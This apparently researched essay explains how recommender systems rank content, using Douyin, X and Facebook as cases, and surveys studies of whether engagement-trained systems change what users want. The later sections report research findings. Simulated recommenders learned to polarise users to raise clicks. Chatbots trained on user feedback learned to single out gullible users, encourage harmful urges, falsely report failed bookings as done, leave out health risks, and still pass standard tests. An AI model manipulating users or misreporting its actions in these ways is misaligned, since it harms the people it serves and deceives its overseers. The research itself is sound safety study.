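# Recommender Systems and Human Preferences: Evidence of Influence and the Risk of Losing Control

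## How recommender systems work and what it means to change a preference

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, articles, goods or posts, for each user. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. The short-video app Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, serves more than 600 million people a day (Feng, *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*). It gains nearly 100 million new videos a day, far more than any staff of editors could sort.

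Researchers and regulators worry that recommender systems change what people want as well as supplying it. Someone who opens an app to watch cooking videos may want something else after a year of its suggestions. They also worry that systems that learn from data could come to steer human choices, and in time infrastructure such as power grids, in ways that people can no longer effectively correct.

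Opinions differ on how much control the companies have today. In 网易's *抖音凭什么管好算法？* (2026), an interview by the business outlet Huxiu, a Douyin employee speaking under a pseudonym says that the algorithm is certainly controllable, because an uncontrollable one could never go live. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, thinks that engineers have very little control over the effects of what they build. Both can be right, because an engineer can rewrite a ranking rule in an afternoon and still fail to foresee how millions of users and creators will respond.

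### The steps of a recommender

The large platforms differ in detail, but most of them work through the same sequence each time somebody opens the app.

Running a careful prediction on billions of posts would take far too long, so the system first uses a fast, rough filter to cut them to a few hundred candidates. Douyin has said it uses a "two-tower" model for this step, and TechNode describes how it works. One neural network turns data about the user into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each video. The closer a video's numbers are to the user's, the more likely the video is to pass the filter.

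A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate post: watch to the end, like, share, comment, follow the creator, or tap "not interested". It bases these estimates on how similar users responded to similar posts. Past behaviour matters far more than age or sex because there is so much of it. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. Douyin's model for this step, called Wide & Deep, has a "wide" part that memorises combinations that were common in past data and a "deep" part that generalises to rare or new ones. The predictions are useful in aggregate but still poor for any one person. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.

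Next the system combines each candidate's probabilities into a single score and sorts the candidates by it. Most platforms then spread the feed over several posters and topics, since sorting by score alone would fill it with one or two favourites. *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序* (心月, 2026) describes Douyin's public demonstration of its pipeline, which also includes a slider for random variation and an "interest clock" that shifts recommendations with the time of day. Human decisions also affect a video's reach. The Douyin employee lists safety review, content quality, hand-written rules and business choices among the factors, and says that the company reviews a video more often and more strictly as it gets more traffic.

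Finally, the user's response becomes new training data. At Douyin this takes minutes.

### Douyin's scoring rule and a worked example

Under pressure from regulators, Douyin published its "recommendation priority formula" in March 2025. As Pandaily's *Douyin’s Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025) gives it, the priority of a video is the predicted probability of a user action times the value weight of that action. With several actions, the products add up:

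score(u, v) = Σₐ P(a | u, v) × w(a)

Here P(a | u, v) is the probability that user u takes action a on video v, and w(a) is the weight the platform gives that action. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score of 2018 had the same form, with an extra adjustment for how close the user was to the poster. A trained model estimates the probabilities, and at Facebook people set the weights by hand.

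The numbers in the following table are invented. They describe two videos that compete for the top place in one user's feed.

| | P(finish) | P(like) | P(share) | Score with weights 1, 4, 10 | Score with weights 1, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Video B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.56 |

If the platform gives a weight of 1 to finishing a video, 4 to a like and 10 to a share, video A scores 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9 and video B scores 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1, so B ranks first. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.56, so A ranks first. The order changes only because the platform values likes and shares differently, since the user, the videos and the predictions are the same in both cases.

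If finishing and liking both have a weight of 1, B overtakes A once a share is worth more than 7.5. Real changes in weights have been larger than that. Facebook at first counted a reshare as 30 times a like, as part of a redesign that it said would show people more from their friends and family. It cut the figure to 1.5 in 2020, after its staff found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Narayanan suspects that this fix also backfired, because comments kept a high weight and divisive posts attract comments. He infers this from the weights, without data on what happened.

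Weights can also be negative. In August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) released the parameters that weight each signal, as Slashdot reported. *X AI Algorithm Update*, a running commentary on the code by a user named Mick, lists a predicted like at 0.708 points and a predicted "not interested" at −55.72, which was −43.2 in August.

When Douyin carried mostly 15-second clips, it ranked them largely by completion rate, the share of viewers who watched to the end. That measure puts longer videos at a disadvantage, however good they are, because fewer people finish them. Cognitive Technology Team's *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, a digest of the company's own explainer, gives this as a reason for adding a "value model" that also accounts for creators' earnings and the health of the platform. These are choices about what the feed is for, and behavioural data can't settle them.

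### Feedback loops and planning horizons

In a feedback loop, recommendations affect behaviour, and that behaviour becomes the data for later recommendations. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated one for an online shop, starting from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. At each step, a simulated customer either took an item from the recommender's list, with a fixed probability, or chose independently from a set of popular items (40%), the customer's own past purchases (40%) and unfamiliar items (20%). The recommender periodically retrained on the resulting purchases. The loop broadened what individual customers bought, but concentrated overall demand on fewer items.

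The independent choices in this model depend on popularity, purchase history and chance. The simulated customers have no underlying tastes that a recommendation could change. A feedback loop can therefore change market-wide behaviour without changing anybody's preferences, so evidence of a loop is not by itself evidence for the first concern.

A loop does not need planning either. Reinforcement learning adds planning by training a system, through trial and error, to choose actions that raise its total reward over time. The planning horizon is how far ahead that reward extends. A ranker that scores only the next like has a horizon of one step.

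The time horizon, like the weights, can reverse a ranking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that clip C would hold a user for 3 minutes today and lead her to watch 3 minutes of similar clips tomorrow, while clip D would hold her for only 2 minutes today but start an interest that leads to 5 minutes of viewing tomorrow. A system that counts only today's viewing ranks C first, but one that counts both days ranks D first, by 7 minutes to 6. Engineers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, in which case D ranks first when 2 + 5γ > 3 + 3γ, or γ > 0.5. The calculation counts only viewing time, so D gets the same score whether it is a good introduction to astronomy or the beginning of a gambling habit.

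In practice, the distinction between short and long horizons is blurred. Douyin's signals include delayed ones, such as whether a user later returns to a saved video or searches for related material, so a simple scoring rule can account for behavior somewhat beyond the next swipe without reinforcement learning.

### Language models in the pipeline

Companies added language models, the systems behind chatbots, to recommenders at several points in 2025 and 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X's ranking system now uses a transformer, the neural network design used in language models, ported from Grok-1. The Chinese shopping platform Taobao also uses a language model in its recommender.

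In July 2026, Douyin added a model that handles text, images and sound to its mode for minors, according to 杨 (2026) in *抖音宣布优化适龄推荐算法，引入多模态大语言模型*. The model examines the videos themselves and picks out suitable ones, human reviewers choose among them, and a model then sorts the chosen videos by age group before the usual matching to the child's tastes. By contrast, the system Douyin described in 2025 correlated behaviour with features of the content and, by the company's own account, did not understand the content at all.

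Since October 2026, Facebook has let users describe their interests in their own words. A language model interprets these descriptions, and the recommender combines them with its existing signals. A written request is a more direct statement of what someone wants than a click. But Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks what happens when a request conflicts with behaviour, for instance when a person asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches the next one to the end. If the recommender treats the request as only one more signal, later behaviour may gradually outweigh it.

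### Exposure, behaviour, belief and preference

Claims that an algorithm "changed" people can refer to four different things, and each calls for its own measurement.

| | Meaning | What would show a change |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | What a person sees | A log of the items the app displayed |
| Behaviour | What the person does | A log of clicks, viewing time, purchases, return visits |
| Belief | What the person takes to be true | The same factual questions, asked before and after |
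| Preference | What the person would choose or value, given the same options and information | Choices or ratings from an identical menu, with the same facts to hand, outside the personalised feed |

When a user's feed begins to include chess videos, her exposure has changed. If she watches them, her behaviour has changed too. If she learns from them that a game can last three minutes, she has a new belief. That belief alone might lead her to try a game, because she always liked quick games and only thought chess was slow. Her preference has changed only if she would now choose chess in a situation where she would earlier have chosen something else given the same facts.

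The public debate in China centres on exposure. An "information cocoon", close to the English "filter bubble", is a narrowing of what a person sees to what already suits them. *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (Dou, 2025) defines the regulators' target as feeds that limit the range of information on offer. Li Liang, a Douyin vice president, has denied that the company's algorithms help to create such bubbles. A person can be in a cocoon without their tastes ever changing, as when a feed shows only football to someone who has always wanted only football. A varied feed may also change tastes a good deal, by introducing people to things they had never tried.

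### Why a change in clicks does not show a change in wants

Most of the data platforms hold is about behaviour, which can change for at least four reasons even when preferences do not.

A temporary need for information can change what people click on. Trattner imagines a reader whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. The reader opens everything about the illness for two weeks, then loses interest when the results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about it. He adds that someone may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear, or to check whether it is true, and that viewing time alone does not reliably show which reason applies.

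Habit is another reason. A person who has opened an app on the train every morning for a year may keep doing so long after they stop enjoying it. This can lead to the opposite error, in which steady use hides a change in preference.

Weak self-control is another reason why behaviour can misrepresent what users want. Platforms train mostly on implicit feedback, such as letting a video run, because they have much more of it than of likes or survey answers. Narayanan argues that this favours quick, automatic reactions over considered ones, and gives the example of an angry video that someone enjoys in the moment and regrets later. Douyin's own research also suggests this, if the employee's account is accurate. He says that an important reason why users leave the app is a strong sense of being hooked, because they have watched a great deal and feel they got nothing from it. He also describes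 New Year videos from parts of Shandong province in which dozens of relatives kowtow to their elders, while commenters fight over whether the custom is feudal. The comments count as engagement, but Douyin says it checks such cases against surveys and cuts back the videos if it finds that people dislike them. The employee has an interest in presenting the company well, but if Douyin does run these surveys, it does not treat clicks as a full record of what its users want.

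The menu may also have changed. On the night of 31 August 2026, Douyin's personalisation failed and users' feeds filled with videos unrelated to their viewing histories. 李 (2026) reported in *抖音推荐算法突然大面积错乱* that some users thought someone had hijacked their accounts. A log of that night would presumably show a sharp break in what people watched, but nobody would conclude that millions of people's tastes had changed overnight. Some users admitted that they often complained of living in an information cocoon, yet did not want it broken like this. That is weak evidence that they prefer personalisation in general, because much of the replacement material was of low quality and kept appearing after they tapped "not interested". Smaller changes to the menu happen all the time. People pay more attention to items near the top of a feed, so a post can gain clicks just by moving up.

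### Why causal evidence is hard to get

Suppose a user watches more and more climbing videos over a year. Her feed may have made her interested in climbing, or she may have joined a climbing gym and the recommender then adjusted to her new interest. Her viewing log looks the same in both cases, and adding the logs of a million similar users would not help tell the two apart.

Random assignment deals with this problem. If a platform randomly assigns people to either a personalised feed or a different one, gyms, friends and the news affect both groups alike on average, so a later difference between the groups comes from the feed. But a difference in clicks does not show that the feed changed people's preferences. During the experiment, the groups are shown different items, so their clicks would differ even if their tastes were identical.

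Researchers therefore need to end the treatment, offer everyone the same options and measure their choices again. If the difference between the groups disappears at once, it came from the options they had been shown. If it fades over some weeks, it looks more like habit. A lasting difference may be a new preference, but it may also come from something that only one group learned, so a good follow-up also asks about beliefs or gives both groups the same facts before they choose.

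Few experiments come close to this standard. Companies constantly run randomised tests, but most are short and track only behaviour, and short tests can mislead even about that. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. It learned this only because it had kept a test running far longer than usual. Narayanan writes that even six months is too slow for most design changes. The recommender being tested also changes over such a period. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes models and input signals that "change frequently". Users also drop out. If those who feel hooked tend to leave, as the Douyin employee says, a comparison of the remaining users will miss some of the people the feed affected most.

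Randomized experiments miss some effects because they assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. If a ranking rule changes what politicians post or what newspapers cover, the control group is exposed to those changes too, so comparing it with the treatment group does not reveal their effect.

Outside researchers can seldom run such tests on a platform without its consent. As of early 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform company had examined the effects of its own algorithms. Barlacchi and colleagues say most work on feedback loops relies on simulation because of platform restrictions, short observation periods and poor reproducibility. In a simulation, unlike in a field experiment, the researcher writes the users' preferences into the program and can directly measure whether they change.

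## Simulated users: whether training for engagement teaches a system to change people

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known argument that recommenders change what people want. A system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by becoming better at finding what a person likes, or by changing the person into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. If changing people raises the reward, a system that learns by trial and error may start doing so without being programmed to, and its designers may see nothing wrong because clicks keep rising.

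### When a change of taste pays

Whether changing a user's taste yields more clicks depends on the planning horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serving a user's present taste yields 0.5 clicks per step. Showing her sensational items yields only 0.3 per step for the first four steps, because she does not yet care for them. By then her taste has shifted, and each later step yields 0.8.

| Steps counted | Total clicks from serving her present taste | Total clicks from pushing sensational items |
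|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

A system that counts only the next step serves her present taste, because that scores 0.5 and pushing scores 0.3. Pushing has the higher total from the seventh step on, so a system that adds up ten steps would push. With a discount factor γ and no end date, pushing scores higher when 0.3(1 − γ⁴) + 0.8γ⁴ > 0.5, that is, when γ is above about 0.80.

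The outcome depends heavily on her new taste earning 0.8 clicks per step. At 0.6, pushing would need thirteen steps to earn more total clicks than not pushing, and at 0.5 it never would. Russell's argument therefore rests on the factual premise that some tastes earn more clicks than others and that content can move people towards them without losing too many clicks along the way.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proved a general version for a person with two possible tastes and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough planning horizon will always earn more reward by causing the change. Their example is Bob, who does not want conspiracy videos but would come to love them. He would rate the first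 one at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever its horizon is longer than two steps, because most of the ratings then come after his tastes have changed.

### Incentives that tuning can bring out

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a system could act on such an incentive even when its engineers meant it to look only one step ahead. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change in a system's input data caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by learning to predict its readers better, by driving away those who are hard to predict, or by changing what the others like. Many systems do not use the last two methods, because their training scores each prediction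 separately. The researchers call the incentive "hidden" in such cases, and they looked for changes in training that would lead a system to act on it.

One test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now but gains it a full point at the next step. Training rewarded the program only for the present step, so it should not have learned to cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did.

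The researchers then added population-based training, a tuning method that runs many copies of a program in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that had happened to cooperate tended to score higher when the method compared them, so they multiplied. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although each copy's own training still ignored the future. Even without this tuning, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed the test in three of five runs.

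Krueger and colleagues also built a toy simulation of a news site. A user who sees an article on some topic always becomes more interested in that topic, and users visit more often when the top article interests them. Over 20 paired runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above about 60%. They stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so their finding is that the tuning method can increase it.

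The proposed remedy was to keep moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit later from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

This matters for real companies because they also tune their systems. A platform that runs several rankers for a month and keeps the one with the best figures is selecting for month-long results, even if each ranker optimises only for the next click. If one ranker shifts users towards more profitable tastes, it has an advantage. It is unknown whether this happens often enough to matter, since a company usually compares a few designs rather than running hundreds of rounds of selection.

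### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) named the behaviour that Russell feared. In "user tampering", a recommender changes a user's opinions or tastes to increase long-run engagement.

The analysis of tampering uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A recommendation affects what the user clicks next, and clicks produce the reward. The recommendation also affects the user's interests, which the system cannot observe, and those interests affect later clicks. As long as there is a path from the recommendation through the interests to the reward, a system could learn to tamper with those interests. Designers cannot easily remove that path, because a recommender has to record how users respond to learn anything, and their responses depend on their interests.

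A system that could learn to tamper does not necessarily do so. To test whether it does, Kasirzadeh and Evans propose also training the same system in an imaginary world that is identical except that recommendations don't affect people's interests. If the system makes different choices in the two worlds, it is exploiting tampering in the world where recommendations do affect interests. This test requires a simulation, because nobody can switch off the influence of content on real people.

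In the researchers' own simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations in a row to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It trained on five kinds of user. For example, a "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking an article from either of the other sources. Each article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The researchers used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy.

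The trained system showed left-leaning users left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leaning. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which these users now clicked more often than at the start. Right-leaning users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. Centrists, on whom the polarising rule had no effect, got centrist articles. The same phases appeared with kinds of user that were not in the training set.

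Polarising users seems to have gained the system hardly any extra clicks. A crude alternative, which chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then stayed with whichever source had the best click rate, got a similar total. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept leading to the polarising strategy although a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. But it also means that, in this setting, a company could give up tampering and lose few clicks.

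The simulation also does not fully separate belief, preference and behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and they represent a change in a simulated user as a change in the probability of a click.

### Estimating the change before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for companies to predict such changes before they release a new recommender. The method uses only the records that platforms already have of the lists users saw and the items they chose. A neural network learns to infer the preferences that would explain each user's next choice. It can then simulate how those preferences would develop under a recommender that no one has used yet. The method needs an assumption about how people choose, given their preferences.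 If that assumption is wrong, the estimates get worse, but the researchers found that errors in predicting choices were a useful warning of this.

The experiment used simulated users, whose true preferences were known. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle. Users gradually adopted "convenient" preferences, meaning ones the feed seemed likely to satisfy. This idea comes from an economic theory of how people choose their own tastes. Users whose preferences were near either of two points on the circle behaved less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. All the users started near 130 degrees, away from both points. A long-horizon recommender drove their preferences strongly towards one region, and a one-step recommender did so more weakly.

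The researchers then scored the items users chose by the users' current tastes, their initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a feed of random items.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

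The long-horizon recommender without a penalty scores highest of the three when judged by users' current tastes, but the choices it led users to make had a slightly negative value when judged by the tastes they started with. An engagement dashboard would show only the column for current tastes.

The penalty restores most of what the users would originally have valued, but it lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues (2022) call this loss slight, though few companies would accept it voluntarily. The loss was about 14% when they trained the systems on their estimated model of users instead of the true one. They say they designed the simulated users so that a long-horizon system would gain by manipulating them, so the results show how the method works in such a case and not how common such cases are.

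### Chatbots and the most susceptible users

The simulations so far used simple invented users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used language models as both the system and the users, and trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from the simulated people. The systems were chatbots rather than recommenders, and they were small by current standards (the largest had 27 billion parameters), but the reward was much like engagement.

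In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs again. Some users would approve if the chatbot encouraged them to act on it, and others would not. Even when only 2% of users would approve, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their character descriptions and encourage them, while it gave everyone else proper advice. The descriptions often hinted that these users were gullible, but the result held without such hints.

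Averages can easily miss bad behavior that is limited to susceptible users. If a chatbot behaved badly with nine in ten of the susceptible 2% of users and with nobody else, 1.8% of all conversations would show a problem. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained chatbots scored about as well as they had before the training.

The remedies only partly worked. One chatbot helped users book tickets, but its booking tool failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior, even when that data made up as much as 75% of the total.

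All of this happened with planning horizons of one or two steps, so a short horizon did not prevent manipulation here. Horizons of up to ten steps made training unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. The therapy chatbot exploited a weakness the users already had, within a single exchange, rather than changing their tastes. The setting closest to Russell's concern involved simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more of the users went ahead. This changed what they did, and perhaps what they believed, but the experiment did not test what they would have chosen given the same facts.

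No real people took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argue that the findings matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers, which seems likely enough. Nobody knows how well a language model imitates those users.

### How tastes move in the models

These models conflict on how tastes change. On the toy news site that Krueger and colleagues built, a left-leaning reader who sees a run of right-wing articles comes to like right-wing articles more. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the same articles make her keener on left-wing ones. The users that Carroll and colleagues simulated in 2022 shift their preferences towards whatever they expect the feed to keep offering.

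*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) added users who resist. In its model, an opinion is a number between −1 and 1. After a click, the user's next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, the opinions around her and the item she clicked on. If she does not click, the item has no direct effect. For example, suppose a user has no social contacts, an original opinion of 0 and a feed that always recommends 1. With invented weights of 0.4 on her original opinion, 0.3 on her latest opinion and 0.3 on the item, she drifts to about 0.43 if she clicks on everything. Once she stops clicking, her opinion moves more than halfway back to 0 at every step.

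A reactive user in this model lowers her chance of clicking each time her opinion moves too far from where it started. If the recommendations and her neighbours' opinions are far enough from her own, that chance eventually falls to zero and the feed no longer influences her directly. It may still influence her through neighbours who keep clicking. She also misses content she would have enjoyed, so the strategy suits only people who care enough about keeping their opinions.

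In the worked example at the start, if users like this noticed that the feed was pushing sensational items at them and clicked less, the system might never reach the steps that earn 0.8, and a system with a long horizon would gain less from pushing. But this assumes that people return to their original opinions when the exposure stops. On the toy news site, an interest that the recommender had raised did not fade by itself.

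The researchers chose these rules because they seemed plausible or because earlier studies suggested them. The polarising rule, for example, draws on a finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. None of the rules comes from measuring how recommendations change real users' tastes. Together the simulations are good evidence that a capable learner will find a strategy of changing people if one exists and is rewarded, but they cannot establish that such a strategy exists on Douyin or YouTube.

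### Do deployed recommenders look ahead?

The main objection to Russell's argument is that recommenders in use optimize only for the next step, so they would not choose 0.3 clicks now to get 0.8 later. Carroll and colleagues agreed in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally worked this way, but described long-horizon training as a growing trend.

Several large companies have published accounts of using reinforcement learning. Facebook described Horizon, its platform for applied reinforcement learning, in 2018. In 2020, its engineers described a system that used the method to control how often the company sends things such as notifications. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite both papers as evidence that major platforms now use reinforcement learning. A system that times notifications influences people's habits more than their tastes, since it decides when to call users back and not what to show them.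 It does need to account for long-term effects, because the negative effects of extra notifications appeared late in Facebook's own test.

YouTube explored longer horizons at around the same time. According to Carroll and colleagues (2024), one of its motives was to avoid clickbait, which is almost the reverse of what Russell feared. Suppose a misleading headline gets 0.9 clicks in one step but lowers the user's trust in the feed, so that each later step gets 0.3 clicks instead of 0.5. A system that considers only one step would show the headline. A system that considers ten steps would leave it out, because the total would be 3.6 clicks with the headline and 5.0 without it.

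The clearest case is Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a recommender to bring users back to the app. Kuaishou released the system across the whole app, and the engineers report lasting gains in retention and daily users. They explain that training for retention is difficult because a user's return comes long after the videos that may have caused it, has many other causes, and is hard to credit to any single video.

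At least one very large platform, Kuaishou, uses a horizon long enough to reward tampering, so the objection no longer holds as a general claim, though it may still hold for many rankers. Nobody has published evidence on whether the tastes of Kuaishou's users changed as a result. A system rewarded for retention might keep people by giving them a craving, or by sparing them the sense of being hooked that the Douyin employee described. Retention is also hard to credit to single videos, which makes it harder for a system to learn a strategy as precise as the three-phase one that the simulated political recommender found.

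Carroll and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them time to produce rewards, but it also brings the delayed drawbacks of influence into the calculation. Which effect is stronger depends on the service.

### Influence without an incentive

Short-sighted systems also change people, even without an incentive to do so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, showed this with the toy news site from 2020. They changed the training so that the recommender could gain nothing by altering users' interests. Over 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. But they still drifted, and some drift occurred even when a recommender chose articles at random.

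The reason is the simulation's rule that people become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender finds a user's favourite topic and shows it repeatedly, so the interest grows quickly, whether or not the system benefits from that growth. If real tastes work like this, predicting clicks well is enough to narrow them. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only where tastes are "stable", meaning they withstand unintended influence. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because people already hear arguments from many sides, but they do not test this.

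*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, October 2026) uses phone location data to simulate a loop of this kind in and around Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. Each area had between 4,000 and 8,000 simulated residents, who kept their real daily schedules. Whenever a resident went out to eat, a recommender suggested 20 places within reach that still had room, and the resident went to one of them. Every week for about three years, the recommender retrained on the last four months of visits, including those it had caused.

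The researchers compared four simple algorithms. They measured income segregation by how unevenly a person's time in these places was spread over people from four income groups, with 0 for an even mix and 1 for meeting only one group. Someone who spends half of that time among one group and a sixth among each of the others scores 0.33. These are the results for Boston:

| How the algorithm ranks places | Accuracy on past visits | Segregation | Places with no simulated visitors |
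|---|---|---|---|
| The resident's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% |
| Similarity to places already visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% |
| Visits by similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% |
| Where people usually go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% |
| No recommender (actual visits) | – | 0.291 | – |

In all four areas, the most accurate algorithm was also the most segregating. It left people 15–21% more segregated than they actually were, because it kept sending them back to familiar places. Among the less segregating algorithms, the two that relied most on other people's visits crowded residents into the same places and left many other places empty.

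Retraining caused much of this. With weekly retraining, 21–71% of places had no simulated visitors by the end, compared with 5–30% when the algorithms were trained only once. A restaurant without a visit in four months dropped out of the data, and the algorithms then stopped recommending it. The losses were heaviest in quiet, poorer neighbourhoods.

None of these algorithms planned ahead, and the residents had no tastes that could change, so the simulation covers only exposure and behaviour. In its main version, residents followed every suggestion, which real diners do not do. When Weng and colleagues had residents in Boston follow between a quarter and three quarters of the suggestions, the algorithms still ranked in the same order on segregation. An empty place in the simulation does not represent a closed business, because people outside the sample kept up their real visits.

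The researchers found a partial remedy that kept the existing algorithm but gave less popular places a bonus in the ranking. In Boston, with accuracy falling by no more than 15%, the share of empty places fell by 54–75%, and segregation fell by 4–14% under three of the four algorithms. The researchers also tried matching the share of less popular places in each person's suggestions to the share in their past visits. This barely helped, because that share was small for most people.

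### Limits on influence and the choice of a baseline

Most proposals to limit a recommender's influence have problems because they use a person's past as the standard. They all have to compare the person as shaped by the recommender with some other version of that person, and the choice of this baseline determines what counts as influence.

Farquhar and colleagues propose a method that builds the comparison into training. They explain it with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a man is standing on it, and the robot could push him into the river. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes him in for the 10 points. Under a "path-specific objective", training values every plan as if the man had stayed where he was. Pushing him in then gains nothing, so the robot goes the long way. If he falls in by accident,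 it takes the short path.

For a recommender, this means calculating the reward as if users' tastes had developed without its influence. Tastes can still change, and the recommender can respond when they do, but it gets no reward for changing them. The designers have to estimate how tastes would have developed without the recommender. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this: simulating users with another recommender the designers trust, applying a general rule for how tastes normally evolve, or assuming that tastes stay as they are. All three worked about equally well on the toy news site, but a real platform could not check whether its estimate was right.

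In 2022 Carroll and colleagues proposed a "trust region" instead. Designers list the changes in taste they consider safe, and training penalises the recommender for causing any others. Carroll and colleagues used two standards for safety, both open to objections: the tastes users began with, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

Judging a recommender by users' initial tastes counts every change in taste as a fault. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed. A recommender that relied on an old model of her would keep showing her very little political content. If Bob already loves conspiracy videos when the system first measures his tastes, it will favor recommendations that keep him that way. Serving initial tastes can even change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek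 Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. An assistant that considers only his original wish will urge him to become a poet and then to remain one.

A random feed is meant to represent having no recommender, but on the toy news site it changed users' interests too. It also contains much that nobody would choose. Douyin's users saw something like it on the night in August 2026 when personalisation failed, and they did not regard it as a return to their natural preferences. For someone who has used such apps since childhood, there may be no record of tastes that a recommender has not influenced.

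In 2024 Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including versions of these. Each either could allow influence that people would object to or was so cautious that it often ruled out everything except doing nothing. One of their own proposals permits influence only if every version of the person, before and after the change, rates the result at least as highly as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This would allow a maths tutor that every version of a student is glad to have, but in Bob's case it allows only inaction. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

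Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the idea that people have a fixed set of preferences. They distinguish passing wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, and argue that all of these form partly through using technology. They conclude that designers should govern the direction in which a system changes people. In their view, the changes should be coherent, rest on good information, stay within bounds that prevent manipulation, leave people more capable, and have people's endorsement on reflection.

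Separating the layers of preference helps with some cases. A feed that gets someone to take up running changes what she wants to do on a Sunday morning, but it may serve a goal she has had for years. Reflective endorsement is a less useful test for Bob, because he would endorse his new taste if asked. Designers would have to show that bad information led him to it, which requires a standard of good information that does not depend on what he now believes.

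## Films and music: experiments that measure taste itself

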